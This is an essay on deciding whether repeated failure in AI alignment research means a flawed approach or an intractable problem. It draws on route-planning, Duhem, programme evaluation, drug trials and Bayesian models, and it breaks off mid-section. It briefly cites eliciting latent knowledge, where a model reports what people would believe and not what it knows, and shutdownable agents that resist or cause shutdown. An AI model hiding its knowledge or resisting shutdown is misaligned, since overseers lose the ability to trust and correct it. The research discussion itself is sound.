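# Failed approach or intractable problem: what repeated failure in AI alignment research shows

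## What is the difference between a failed approach and an intractable problem?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers stated several of its problems precisely years ago and have tried many times to solve them, but for some, no proposed solution has fully held up. Some people conclude from such a record that nobody can solve the problem, or at least not in the time that matters, and that everyone should plan to do without a solution. Others conclude that the methods tried so far shared a mistake, and that someone who avoids it may still succeed.

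A failed approach and an intractable problem can produce the same list of failures. Telling them apart requires a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech, and these are easiest to define with an example from outside AI.

### Problem, formulation, approach, attempt

A *problem* is an outcome somebody wants, stated without mentioning any method for reaching it. For example, a courier firm wants to deliver its parcels every day with little driving.

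A *formulation* is one precise version of a problem, with its assumptions, resources and standard of success. One formulation of the courier's problem is to take any list of addresses and the distances between them, find the shortest round trip that visits each address once, and prove that it is the shortest, all within an hour on one computer. Mathematicians call the core of this the travelling salesman problem. Another formulation is to find a round trip at most 5% longer than the shortest. The firm would probably be just as happy with that.

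An *approach* is a family of methods that share a central idea. One approach for the firm is to list every possible round trip and compare their lengths. Another is to build the trip one stop at a time, always sending the driver to the nearest remaining address. An *attempt* is one try at a formulation using an approach, such as one programmer's code running on Tuesday's 20 addresses.

Suppose the programmer lists every trip. Twenty addresses allow 19!/2 different round trips, about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checks a billion per second needs almost two years. Better code might run ten times faster, but a twenty-first address multiplies the work by 20, so every attempt of this kind will fail once there are enough addresses. A manager who saw only those attempts might well conclude that nobody can find the shortest trip through 20 addresses.

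The manager would be wrong. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that finds the shortest route through each small set of addresses and uses those routes to find the shortest ones through larger sets. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n addresses. At a billion steps per second, 20 addresses take about 420 million steps and under half a second. The approach changed, while the formulation and the computer stayed the same.

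A problem is *intractable* when no approach that people could carry out with the available time and resources would solve it. Calling a problem intractable is a claim about all feasible approaches, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a single success would refute it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that everything so far has failed.

### Four meanings of "cannot be solved"

Intractable is still weaker than impossible, and people who call a problem unsolvable may mean any of four things.

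People who call a problem intractable may mean that it is logically impossible to solve. If a delivery firm forbids its drivers to use any road twice, and one address can be reached by only one road, no round trip can include that address. More money and faster computers make no difference, so the firm has to change its rule.

They may mean that it is computationally hard. A solution exists and a known procedure would find it, but large cases take more steps than any computer could finish in a useful time. With 60 addresses instead of 20, the 1962 method needs about 130,000 years at a billion steps per second. Programmers now have faster methods, but none is known to be fast on every list, and most computer scientists suspect that no such method exists. The firm may still find a good enough route, since it does not face every possible list and can accept a trip slightly longer than the shortest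 one.

People who call a problem intractable may mean that it is beyond present tools. Planning a route that avoids all of tomorrow's traffic jams, for example, requires a forecast that nobody can make today. Such a forecast hasn't been proved impossible, but nobody knows when, or whether, someone will learn to make it.

Or they may mean only that nobody can solve it in time. The firm might know that surveying the roads for six months would produce a better map, but the parcels are due tonight. This last meaning is especially important for AI, because a safety method that arrives several years after the systems that needed it is too late for its main use.

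Computer scientists usually keep the word "intractable" for computational hardness. Someone deciding what to do about an alignment problem needs the wider sense, in which any of the four can make a problem intractable, because each leaves that person without a solution. But they need different replies. An argument that better tools are coming doesn't answer a proof of impossibility, and a proof that no method works on every case is weak evidence about the cases that actually come up.

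### What a failure can be blamed on

An attempt may fail for reasons ranging from a typing error to the problem itself being intractable. The table lists these explanations from narrowest to widest.

| What is at fault | In the courier's case | What remains worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| The execution | The programmer entered two distances wrongly | The same method, done properly |
| The method | Always driving to the nearest address leaves long detours for the end of the day | Other methods, including close relatives |
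| An assumption that a family of methods shares | Every method tried so far fixes one stop at a time and never revises an earlier choice | Methods that drop the assumption |
| The formulation | The firm demands a proven shortest trip, for any list, within an hour | The same problem with a different standard, other assumptions or more resources |
| The problem | No feasible way of delivering the parcels with little driving exists | Doing without: fewer deliveries or a bigger fuel bill |

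Each row of the table rules out more future work than the one above it, so it should require more evidence. In practice, people often go straight from the top row to the bottom one, or refuse to move past the top row. The boundaries between rows are also partly a matter of choice, because whether two methods count as relatives that share an assumption depends on how finely one describes them.

Worse, a failure alone does not show which row applies. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic argument for this early in the twentieth century. To test a hypothesis H, a physicist derives a prediction and checks whether the predicted event occurs. Deriving the prediction always requires other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. If the event does not occur, Duhem wrote in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, there is "at least one error" among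 H and A₁ to Aₙ, but the experiment does not show where. Philosophers call this holist underdetermination (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

His best example concerns light. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault carried out the measurement and found that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the test, seems to have thought that such a result would finish off the projectile idea for good. Duhem disagreed. Foucault had refuted the whole system that Newton and his successors accepted, and the mistake might have been in what they assumed about the forces between the projectiles and the water. Had physicists thought it worth the trouble, Duhem believed, they could have built a projectile theory that fitted Foucault's result. (Physicists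 did come back to particles of light in the twentieth century, though of a very different kind from Newton's.)

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer where the illness is from symptoms of the whole body.

He was writing about tests of physical theories, which he distinguished from practical jobs such as lighting a bulb, where people simply rely on accepted theory. An attempt at an alignment problem is more like lighting the bulb than testing a theory, but the same logic applies. If the bulb stays dark, the fault could be in the wiring, the battery, the bulb or the electrician's understanding of circuits, and the darkness alone does not show which.

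A team whose twentieth version of a method has just failed can always blame the code without contradicting itself, but that doesn't make the excuse reasonable. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan argues against treating a belief as reasonable just because logic permits it. He follows Duhem, who granted that an opinion can be free of contradiction and still be "perfectly unreasonable". Whether the team's excuse is reasonable depends on evidence about the parts, such as whether anyone has tested the code separately. Researchers who work on software can often test parts separately to a greater extent than Duhem's physicists could, if they take the trouble.

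### How other fields locate a failure

Programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes achieve their aims, routinely distinguishes between two kinds of failure. The American sociologist Edward Suchman set out the basic distinction in a 1969 essay reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research*. Most programmes pursue their final goal indirectly, by trying to change an intermediate process that supposedly leads to it, so they can fail in two places. In a *programme failure*, which many evaluators call implementation failure, the programme does not change the intermediate process. In a *theory failure*, it changes the process but does not achieve the goal. Suchman's example is an obesity clinic meant to reduce heart disease. If the patients do not lose weight, the programme has failed. If they lose weight but get heart disease just as often as before, the theory that linked weight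 to heart disease was wrong, and a better-run clinic would not help.

Suchman's two categories are coarser than the five rows above. A clinic may follow its manual exactly and still get nobody to lose weight, which is a fault in the method, not the execution. *Unpacking Black Boxes* (Astbury and Leeuw, 2010) recounts a slightly different distinction made by Carol Weiss, another founder of the field. She separated implementation theory, which covers how staff carry out the programme, from programme theory, which covers the response in participants that is supposed to produce the result. If contraceptive counselling reduces pregnancies, the counselling is the activity, and the mechanism might be what women learn from it, the confidence it gives them, or the weakening of a taboo. So "counselling failed" could mean that any one of several different ideas was wrong, or that none was wrong and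 the sessions were badly run.

The practical remedy is to measure the links in between. *The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, works through an imaginary scheme that gives people seven apples a week to improve their health, on the theory that apples supply vitamin C. An evaluator who records only health at the end learns that the scheme did or did not work. An evaluator who also records deliveries, eating and vitamin C levels learns a lot more:

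- If the apples never arrived, the implementation failed.
- If they arrived and people left them in the bowl, the scheme failed to engage its participants.
- If people ate them and vitamin C stayed flat, the theory broke at an early link.
- If vitamin C rose and health did not, it broke at a later one.

Health could also improve although vitamin C does not. The scheme would then have succeeded for a reason its designers did not have in mind, so they should be careful about replacing the apples with tablets.

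Real trials have used the same technique. In *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial*, Mbuya, Jones and colleagues (2015) describe their plan to measure four steps between the training of village health workers and the growth of children in a trial of hygiene and infant feeding in rural Zimbabwe. They also cite an earlier trial in Guatemala, Pakistan, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which young children given meat every day and those given a fortified cereal with the same calories grew equally well. That result alone might have reflected poor delivery in one of the groups. But evaluators had checked home visits, food deliveries, how well mothers remembered the advice, and how much of the food the children ate, and found no difference between the groups on any of these. Those checks made it a good deal more likely that the meat really had no advantage over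 the cereal. Such checks seem to be uncommon. *To Flop is Human* criticizes applied social scientists for giving little serious attention to why an intervention disappointed, even when the trial was well run.

The same gap appears in drug development, where the stakes are higher. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, a drug can work only if enough of it reaches the right place in the body for long enough, it binds to its target there, and it changes the target's activity sufficiently. Unless all three happen, a trial doesn't test the idea behind the drug, that changing this target helps against this disease. If the drug never reached the brain, patients who fail to improve are no evidence against the idea.

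Pfizer reviewed 44 of its drug programmes that reached a decision in Phase II trials between 2005 and 2009. In these mid-stage trials, a company usually gets its first serious evidence on whether a drug works. Kelly and West (2020) report in *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* that only 32% of the programmes had a positive outcome, and that lack of efficacy accounted for most of the failures. In 43% of cases, the reviewers could not conclude whether anyone had tested the mechanism adequately, as *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development* also reports.

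One of the world's largest drug companies ran expensive trials on patients, and in 43% of cases it could not tell afterwards whether it had tested the underlying idea. Kelly and West make the stronger claim that nearly all the terminated programmes had failed to test their mechanism adequately. The 43% figure shows only that the company could not tell whether they had. It also comes from one company's review of its own work over a few years, so the exact number may not apply elsewhere.

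Individual trials show both conditions. *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* attributes the failure of the drug BNC210 in a Phase II trial to too little of it getting into patients' systems. If that is right, the trial left the idea behind the drug largely untested. A lung cancer trial with 304 patients, INTR@PID Lung 037, is much harder to interpret. It compared pembrolizumab, an established drug, with bintrafusp alfa, a new one that also blocked a second biological pathway. The sponsors stopped the trial when the new drug showed no prospect of doing better. *Computer-Aided Drug Design for Immunosuppressive Tumor Microenvironment Reprogramming* lists explanations that still fit the result. The trial may have enrolled patients whose tumours did not depend on the second pathway, blocking that pathway may add little for anyone, side effects may have cancelled out a real benefit,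 or the average may have hidden a benefit in some subgroup. Each explanation would call for different research next.

### Three alignment cases, and who pays for a wrong diagnosis

Alignment research has at least three problems with long enough records of failure to need this kind of diagnosis.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model get them wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined closely.

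Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what people would believe. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed it in 2021. Its researchers considered a series of proposed training methods and described a scenario in which each would fail.

A shutdownable agent shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Utility indifference is a design that adds a compensating payoff so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. Its own proponents described flaws in the design.

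These failures include working code that attackers beat, training methods that failed in theoretical analysis, and mathematical designs with unwanted consequences. They are so different that there is no reason to expect one diagnosis to fit all three.

The diagnosis matters most to whoever decides where researchers and money go. Suppose a foundation can pay ten people to work on one of these problems. If past attempts were poorly executed, it should fund the same line of work with better engineers. If they failed because of an assumption they all shared, a tenth person trained in the same tradition would add very little, and the money should go to someone who rejects the assumption, who may well have the weakest publication record of the applicants. If the problem was badly formulated, the foundation should hire people willing to spend a year restating the goal, even though they may have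 no results to show for it. If the problem is intractable, it should fund arrangements that work without a solution, such as strict limits on what an AI system may do unsupervised, or fund people to make the case against building the system at all.

A foundation that gives up on a solvable problem leaves people without a protection they could have had. Continuing to fund an intractable problem wastes money and years of able people's work. It may do further harm if AI developers take the funding as a sign that a solution is coming and build systems that depend on it.

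## How far should repeated failure lower our estimate that a problem can be solved?

A foundation deciding whether to keep funding work on a stalled problem needs at least a rough probability that anyone can solve it. Failures should lower that probability, since attempts on a solvable problem sometimes succeed. How far it should fall depends on how often the same attempts would have failed on a solvable problem.

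Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how far the estimate should fall. Suppose the foundation starts 80% confident that the problem is solvable, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the attempts would have failed half the time even on a solvable problem, the foundation halves its odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If they would have failed nine times in ten, the odds fall only to 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

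Nobody can look up how often such attempts fail on solvable problems, so people need a model to estimate it. Three formal models help, all using *track-record evidence*, the fact that attempts have failed, without an explanation of why. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

### Counting the effort

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He supposes that a problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources, and that work on it achieves nothing until the resources spent reach D, when the problem is completely solved. For problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows D to within a factor of ten.

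Cotton-Barratt represents this ignorance by treating D as *log-uniform* between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. This means that every doubling of effort within the range has the same chance of reaching the solution, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 10,000 and 20,000. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is

F(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

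One reader asked him how long to practise Harry Potter's levitation spell before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the formula assumes a solution exists, and said that anyone who doubts this can add a separate probability for it. If p is the probability that the problem is solvable, Bayes' theorem gives

P(solvable, after z without success) = p(1 − F) / (p(1 − F) + 1 − p)

Suppose a problem is 80% likely to be solvable and, if it is, would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The field has spent 1,000 researcher-years without finding a solution. It has worked through two of the four factors of ten, so F, the chance that a solvable problem would have been solved by now, is one half. The estimate that the problem is solvable falls from 80% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%.

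| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance of a solution by 10,000 researcher-years | Chance that the next 100 researcher-years bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 21% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0% | 0.2% |

The second column falls slowly because people who thought a problem might take 100,000 researcher-years have no reason to be very surprised when 1,000 are not enough. But if the field will never get more than 10,000 researcher-years, the third column is the relevant one for judging whether the problem is intractable. In that column, the first 1,000 researcher-years without success lower the chance of a solution from 60% to 33%.

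The last column falls even faster. A funder can reasonably believe both that a problem is probably solvable and that the next grant will almost certainly not solve it. People who argue about whether to "give up" on a problem often seem to confuse these two estimates.

All these figures depend on the upper end of the range, which is a guess. If the hardest plausible case were 2,000 researcher-years instead of 100,000, the same 1,000 researcher-years of failed work would cut the estimate from 80% to 34%. If it were ten million, the estimate would fall only to 73%.

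The upper limit also has the strange effect of making each doubling of effort more likely to succeed than the last. After 10 researcher-years without a solution, the chance that the next doubling solves the problem is 6%. It rises to 10% after 1,000 and 15% after 10,000, although by then the problem is as likely as not to be unsolvable. The chance rises only because the model assumes that a solution, if there is one, must be found before 100,000. Cotton-Barratt also describes an alternative without an upper limit, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success from one more unit of effort is α/z, where z is the effort already spent and α is a constant that someone has to estimate. Each doubling then has the same chance of success, however long people have been failing. This version assumes that the problem is solvable, so it too needs a separate probability that the problem is unsolvable.

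We can also work backwards from a drop in someone's estimate to test whether their pessimism is consistent. Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, but would lower that to below 10% after a certain amount of work without success. A fall from 25% to 10% cuts the odds from 1:3 to 1:9, so she must think that, if the design were possible, that much work would have had at least a two-thirds chance of producing it. If she would never have claimed that beforehand, she is giving up too quickly.

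Early failures are sometimes no evidence about whether a problem can be solved. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with a predictable, repetitive part that requires 1,000 units of resources and another part of unknown difficulty. Nobody could have finished it with 900 units, so failing by then is no evidence that the task is impossible. A field that has spent its first years building equipment or training people is in this position.

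The model's main weakness for diagnosing a failure is that it counts effort but doesn't account for what people worked on. A thousand researcher-years on one idea lower the estimate exactly as much as a thousand spread over fifty ideas.

### Flawed approach or hard problem

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) accounts for the difference between a flawed approach and a hard problem. Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, imagines someone who can think up any number of approaches to a problem. Each approach is valid with probability v, independently of the others, and otherwise flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, at an average rate of λ per unit of effort. λ is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard, and the solver doesn't know which.

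Suppose the solver puts K units of effort into one approach. If it is flawed, which has probability 1 − v, failure is certain. If it is valid, failure has probability e^(−λK), which shrinks as effort grows. Adding the two cases gives S = 1 − v + v·e^(−λK). With n approaches and K units on each, the chance of no success anywhere is

Sⁿ = (1 − v + v·e^(−λK))ⁿ

The solver works this out once with the easy rate and once with the hard rate. If h is the initial probability that the problem is hard, the probability after all the failures is

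P(hard) = h·S_hardⁿ / (h·S_hardⁿ + (1 − h)·S_easyⁿ)

Suppose 30% of approaches are valid, λ is 1 on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Someone spends 20 units of effort on a single approach and fails. The chance of this is 70% if the problem is easy and 74% if it is hard. These figures are close because the approach was probably flawed, in which case it would have failed however hard the problem was. The failure therefore lowers the chance that the approach is valid from 30% to about 3%, but raises the chance that the problem is hard only from 50% to 51%.

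Suppose the same 20 units are instead split among ten approaches, two units each. All ten would fail 5% of the time on an easy problem and 57% of the time on a hard one. If all ten fail, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 92%, while each approach still has a 24% chance of being valid.

| How 20 units of failed effort were divided | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that any one of the approaches is valid | Chance that the problem is unsolvable, if "hard" means that no approach ever works |
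|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approach, 20 units | 51% | 3% | 59% |
| 2 approaches, 10 units each | 57% | 8% | 67% |
| 5 approaches, 4 units each | 77% | 17% | 85% |
| 10 approaches, 2 units each | 92% | 24% | 95% |
| 20 approaches, 1 unit each | 97% | 28% | 99% |

The last column is there because a hard problem in the main version of Wu's model is still solvable, but takes ten times as long. Wu also considers the case where the hard rate is zero, so nobody can solve a hard problem by any approach. This is closer to what people mean by an intractable problem, and the pattern is the same. However long people work on one approach, its failure cannot raise the chance that the problem is unsolvable above 59% in this example, because at most 30% of approaches would work even if the problem were solvable.

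Forty papers that refine one idea without success are strong evidence against that idea but weak evidence about the problem. If the same effort goes into ten ideas, and people drop each one after a few months, that is good evidence that the problem is hard, though a few months is too little time to justify dismissing any of the ten. This holds only if the approaches can succeed or fail independently, which they cannot if they share a mistaken assumption.

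The failure of other approaches can even make an abandoned approach more likely to be valid. If someone gives the first approach two units of effort and fails, its chance of being valid drops from 30% to 17%. After nine other approaches have failed in the same way, it rises back to 24%, because the solver now has reason to think that the first attempt failed through lack of time. But as Wu points out, the next unit of work on it becomes less likely to produce a breakthrough, because the approach will probably take longer.

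More failure can also make the problem look easier. If the solver keeps working on the same ten approaches until each has had 20 units of effort instead of two, the chance that the problem is hard falls from 92% to 64%. A valid approach would probably have solved even a hard problem by then, so the most likely explanation is that all ten were flawed, and the failure of flawed approaches provides no evidence about the problem's difficulty. With unlimited effort on a fixed set of approaches, the estimate returns to its starting value.

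But this reversal depends on what makes a problem hard. In Wu's main version, valid approaches are as common on hard problems as on easy ones and only take longer. The result changes if they work equally fast on both but make up only 3% of approaches to a hard problem, compared with 30% for an easy one. If ten approaches then fail after two units of effort each, the chance that the problem is hard is 94%. With 20 units each, it rises to 96%. The thoroughness of past failures is therefore reassuring only if there is some reason to think that good approaches to the problem are slow rather than rare.

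People also tend to try their best ideas first, so later failures tend to be weaker evidence than early ones. Wu assumes that all approaches start with the same chance of being valid, though he discusses relaxing this. If no approach works on a hard problem, the exhaustive failure of an approach that had a 30% chance of working on an easy one multiplies the odds that the problem is easy by 0.7. For an approach that had a 5% chance, the factor is 0.95, so it takes about seven such failures to lower the odds as much as one failure of a 30% approach.

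### Nothing to find, or the wrong people looking

People may also fail because they lack the skill, mathematics or computers that the problem requires. *The No Alternatives Argument*, by the philosophers Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), presents a model that includes this possibility, though its purpose is to determine whether failure to find alternatives to a scientific theory is evidence for that theory. Physicists sometimes trust a theory that no experiment can yet test, partly because long searches have turned up no alternative. Particle physicists were confident for this kind of reason that they would find a Higgs particle, years before they had a machine that could produce one.

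Their model has four variables. T is whether the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative and found none. D is everything else that affects the search, including how difficult the problem is and how clever and well equipped the scientists are. The variables form a network with arrows from Y to T, from Y to F and from D to F. There is no arrow between T and F, so a failed search can change our confidence in the theory only by changing our estimate of Y.

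They make five assumptions:

- For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failed search says nothing further about whether the theory is adequate.
- D and Y are independent.
- With more alternatives, a failed search is never more likely. With greater difficulty, it is never less likely.
- With more alternatives, the theory is never more likely to be adequate.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

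From these they prove that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory. Let dⱼ be the probability of difficulty level j, yᵢ the probability of exactly i alternatives, tᵢ the chance that the theory is adequate if there are i, and fᵢⱼ the chance of finding none if there are i and the difficulty is j. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)·P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all difficulty levels j and all pairs of numbers i and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative. If i is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never below zero, and the last assumption ensures that at least one product is above it. The result survives even if the number of alternatives may be infinite, provided that this isn't certain.

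The same network can model a stalled problem without T. Y is now the number of workable solutions, and F is the fact that nobody has found one. T is unnecessary because the funder's question is whether Y is zero. Dawid and colleagues also prove that any evidence that becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows must lower the expected number of alternatives. Failure to find a solution is less likely when more solutions exist, so F must lower the expected value of Y.

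Dawid and colleagues show that repeated failure also tends to support the claim that the problem is too difficult for the people working on it, and may support this claim more strongly than the conclusion they were hoping for.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that no solution exists and an independent 50% chance that the problem is beyond the present searchers. If a solution exists, capable searchers miss it 10% of the time and outmatched ones 90%. If nobody finds a solution, the chance that none exists rises from 20% to 33%, and the chance that the searchers are outmatched rises from 50% to 77%. The remaining 67% chance that a solution exists is the same as in the example of the 1,000 researcher-years, but here we can see that much of it comes from cases where these searchers would probably never find the solution.

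Information about the searchers then becomes valuable. If the funder learns that they were capable of finding a solution if one existed, the chance that no solution exists rises from 33% to 71%. If the funder learns that they were outmatched, it falls back to 22%. The funder therefore has good reason to check what else the same people have achieved, and whether researchers with stronger mathematics or more computing power have ever tried.

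### What the critics dispute

The assumption that D and Y are independent looks doubtful for research problems, which are often difficult because few solutions exist. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, challenges the link between Y and T. He sees no reason why having more rivals should make a theory less probable, unless one already accepts the kind of non-empirical evidence that the theorem is meant to establish. In his counterexample, five of ten equally likely hypotheses imply some background claim. Evidence then eliminates one of those five, which makes the background claim less likely. He argues that the probability of each of the other four should therefore fall from 10% to just under 9.9%, although they now have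 fewer rivals.

Van Basshuysen's counterexample does not work because he counts the same evidence twice. The background claim lost support only because the first hypothesis was eliminated. Ordinary use of Bayes' theorem raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 11%, and his figures add up to slightly more than 100%. His general complaint is stronger, because the effect of eliminating a rival can depend on which rival it was. But the dispute hardly matters for stalled problems, since the link from Y to T plays no part in estimating whether a solution exists.

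A more damaging objection for anyone assessing a stalled problem is that the theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support. If the searchers in the example had a 99% chance of missing a solution when one existed, their failure would raise the chance that none exists from 20% to 20.2%. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field.

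The reply depends on the word "successful". Dawid had already accepted, in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), that the argument cannot be shown to give significant support on its own and needs to be combined with a field's track record. If theories without known alternatives have usually later passed their tests in some field, a failed search for alternatives there deserves more weight. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) cites a later statement of the same view, that such an assessment has to combine at least two separate arguments. The equivalent for a stalled problem would be a record of how often people in the field solved comparable problems that turned out to have solutions. A young field has few finished problems from which to build such a record.

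In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti rejects the premise that a whole community has ever searched long enough and come up with only one idea. He suspects that when a theory seems to have no alternatives before any experiment has been done, people have often excluded them by definition, insisting on conditions that only the favoured theory meets.

"Nobody has found a solution" can likewise be true by definition, if every recorded attempt failed only because it didn't meet one strict formulation of the problem, such as the courier firm's demand for a provably shortest trip.

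### What the models leave out

All three models record an attempt only as a success or a failure. Suppose the courier firm will accept a trip at most 5% longer than the shortest, and four successive methods give trips that are 40%, 20%, 9% and 6% longer. In these models, that record counts the same as four trips that were all 40% longer, yet most people would rightly think the firm more likely to succeed after the improving record. Bayes' theorem allows for this if it is applied to the whole record. Steady improvement is more likely when the target can be reached, so a series of failures can raise the estimate that a problem is solvable. If the last few methods had all come out at 6%, that would suggest a limit, at least for methods of that type.

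Near misses are hard to interpret because most of the work may still remain. Cotton-Barratt notes in his Global Priorities Project essay that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of the difficulty, so finishing the other parts barely helps. A courier firm would be happy with a route only 0.1% longer than the shortest possible one, but finding such a route does little to help prove which route is shortest. When an alignment proposal works in every case but one, researchers have to examine whether that case is a detail or contains the difficulty of the original problem.

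Difficulty also stays fixed in all three models. In reality, researchers get new tools, and earlier failures are mainly evidence about the old ones. Wu suggests future work on changing difficulty, including the possibility that attempts themselves make the remaining problem easier or harder.

The last gap is the starting probability that a problem is solvable. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could estimate the distribution of problem difficulty by looking at a broad class of problems that others have solved. This may help estimate how long solvable problems take, but it cannot show what share of problems are unsolvable, because a collection of solved problems contains none of those. In the example of the 1,000 researcher-years, someone who starts at 95% ends at 90%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 33%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between their estimates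 has grown from 45 to 57 percentage points.

They do agree that the failures should halve the odds. A researcher who wants to persuade both of them would do better to report and defend that factor than a final probability. The factor depends on an assumed range of difficulty, which is open to dispute, but the two can argue about that range by looking at how much work comparable problems have taken.

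## How many of the attempts were independent of one another?

Ten failed approaches are strong evidence of a hard problem only if each could have succeeded even when the others failed. Researchers in one field read the same papers, use the same tools and often start from a premise that none of them has checked. If that premise is false, their attempts all fail for the same reason, and after the first few, further failures add almost no evidence that the problem is hard.

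### One assumption behind every attempt

Suppose that every attempt at a problem relies on the same assumption, which is false with probability c. If it is false, every attempt fails. If it is true and the problem is solvable, each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that all n attempts fail although the problem is solvable is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

This has the same form as Wu's formula for a single approach, with c as the chance that the approach is flawed. As attempts accumulate, the second term shrinks towards zero but c stays constant.

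Suppose c is 0.3, p is 0.1, and people start out 80% confident that the problem is solvable. If 50 attempts fail, their confidence falls to 55%. Another thousand failed attempts based on the same assumption would lower it by less than half a percentage point. If the 50 attempts had been independent, each with a 10% chance of success, their failure would have lowered confidence to 2%.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of sharing an assumption, because the independent attempts are also more likely to succeed, since they run no risk of a false assumption. A fairer comparison gives each attempt its own assumption, with a 30% chance of being false, which lowers the estimate to 10%. The table shows the cases in between, where the 50 attempts are divided equally among several unrelated assumptions.

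| Separate assumptions | Attempts relying on each | Chance that the problem is solvable, after all 50 fail | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55% | 16 |
| 2 | 25 | 33% | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 16% | 42 |
| 10 | 5 | 12% | 47 |
| 50 | 1 | 10% | 50 |

The *effective number of attempts* is the number of fully independent attempts that would have lowered the estimate by the same amount. In this example, if all the attempts share one assumption, that number can't exceed 17, no matter how many attempts are made. But attempts spread across five assumptions are nearly as informative as attempts spread across fifty, so a field doesn't need every researcher to start from a different assumption.

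Thorough attempts lose even more of their value as evidence when they share an assumption. If each has a 90% chance of succeeding when the assumption is true, the first failure lowers the estimated chance that the problem is tractable from 80% to 60%, and the next 99 failures lower it only to 55%. Together, the hundred failures provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

The model also implies that the next attempt should avoid an assumption that many failed attempts shared. After 50 failures on one assumption with p at 0.1, a fifty-first attempt that relies on it has a 0.07% chance of success, compared with about 5% for an otherwise equally good attempt that doesn't need it.

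### Two rough ways to count

People rarely know c. Two simpler formulas need less information, though both can mislead.

The first comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose someone averages n measurements, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

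m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, 200 attempts with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 10 independent attempts. More attempts would barely raise m, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

But a funder wants to know how likely it was that every attempt would fail, and the correlation between pairs of attempts doesn't determine that. In the example with one shared assumption, the assumption has a 30% chance of making every attempt fail, yet the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts on a solvable problem is only 0.03. For 50 attempts, the formula gives 19 independent attempts, not far from the true figure of 16. For a thousand, it gives 30, while the true figure is still below 17.

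If every attempt has failed, the outcomes don't vary, so nobody can calculate a correlation from them. Researchers have to guess it or estimate it from another problem where a few attempts succeeded.

The second formula measures how widely people have spread their effort. If approach i received a share sᵢ of the total, the effective number of approaches is

1 / Σ sᵢ²

Four approaches that received equal shares of the effort count as four. If one received 70% and the other three 10% each, they count as 1.9.

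The effective number of approaches depends heavily on how they are divided. If a critic splits the 70% approach into seven variants with 10% each, the same field has ten effective approaches. The formula also treats different approaches as independent, although all four may rely on the same assumption. A low number is a useful warning, but someone has to check what the approaches have in common before a high number shows much.

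### Programmers who made the same mistakes

People's attempts may not be independent even when they work separately. Software engineers once hoped that separation would be enough. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail on the same input.

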